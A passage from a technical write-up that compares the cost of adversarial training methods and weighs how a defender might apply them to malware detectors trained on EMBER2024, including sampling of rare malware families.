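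| Retraining language models, Howe and colleagues | Spam and other text tasks | 20,000 per task | 0.8% |
| SiPBA, Cao and colleagues | Emails | Up to 75,419 | 2.9% |
| Free training, one-step training, FAST-BAT and ATTA | ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 49% |
| AdvXL, Wang and colleagues | DataComp-1B | About 1.3 billion | About 500 times |

The methods in the last two rows can process enough examples for a malware dataset, but their attacks change pixels along a gradient. A defender could apply the same attacks to the 2,568 features in EMBER2024. However, Dyrmishi and colleagues found that this kind of training gave their malware detector almost no protection against edited files.

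Editing real files is much slower, so the approach of Howe and colleagues may be more useful for malware. At Gym-malware's speed, attacking 200 files would take about 19 minutes per round, while attacking all the malicious files in EMBER2024 would take 87 machine-days. The 19 minutes would stay the same if the dataset doubled. But a random sample of 200 would often miss rare malware. A family that makes up 0.1% of the malicious files would have an 18% chance of appearing in any one round, so the defender would need to sample by family or run many rounds.
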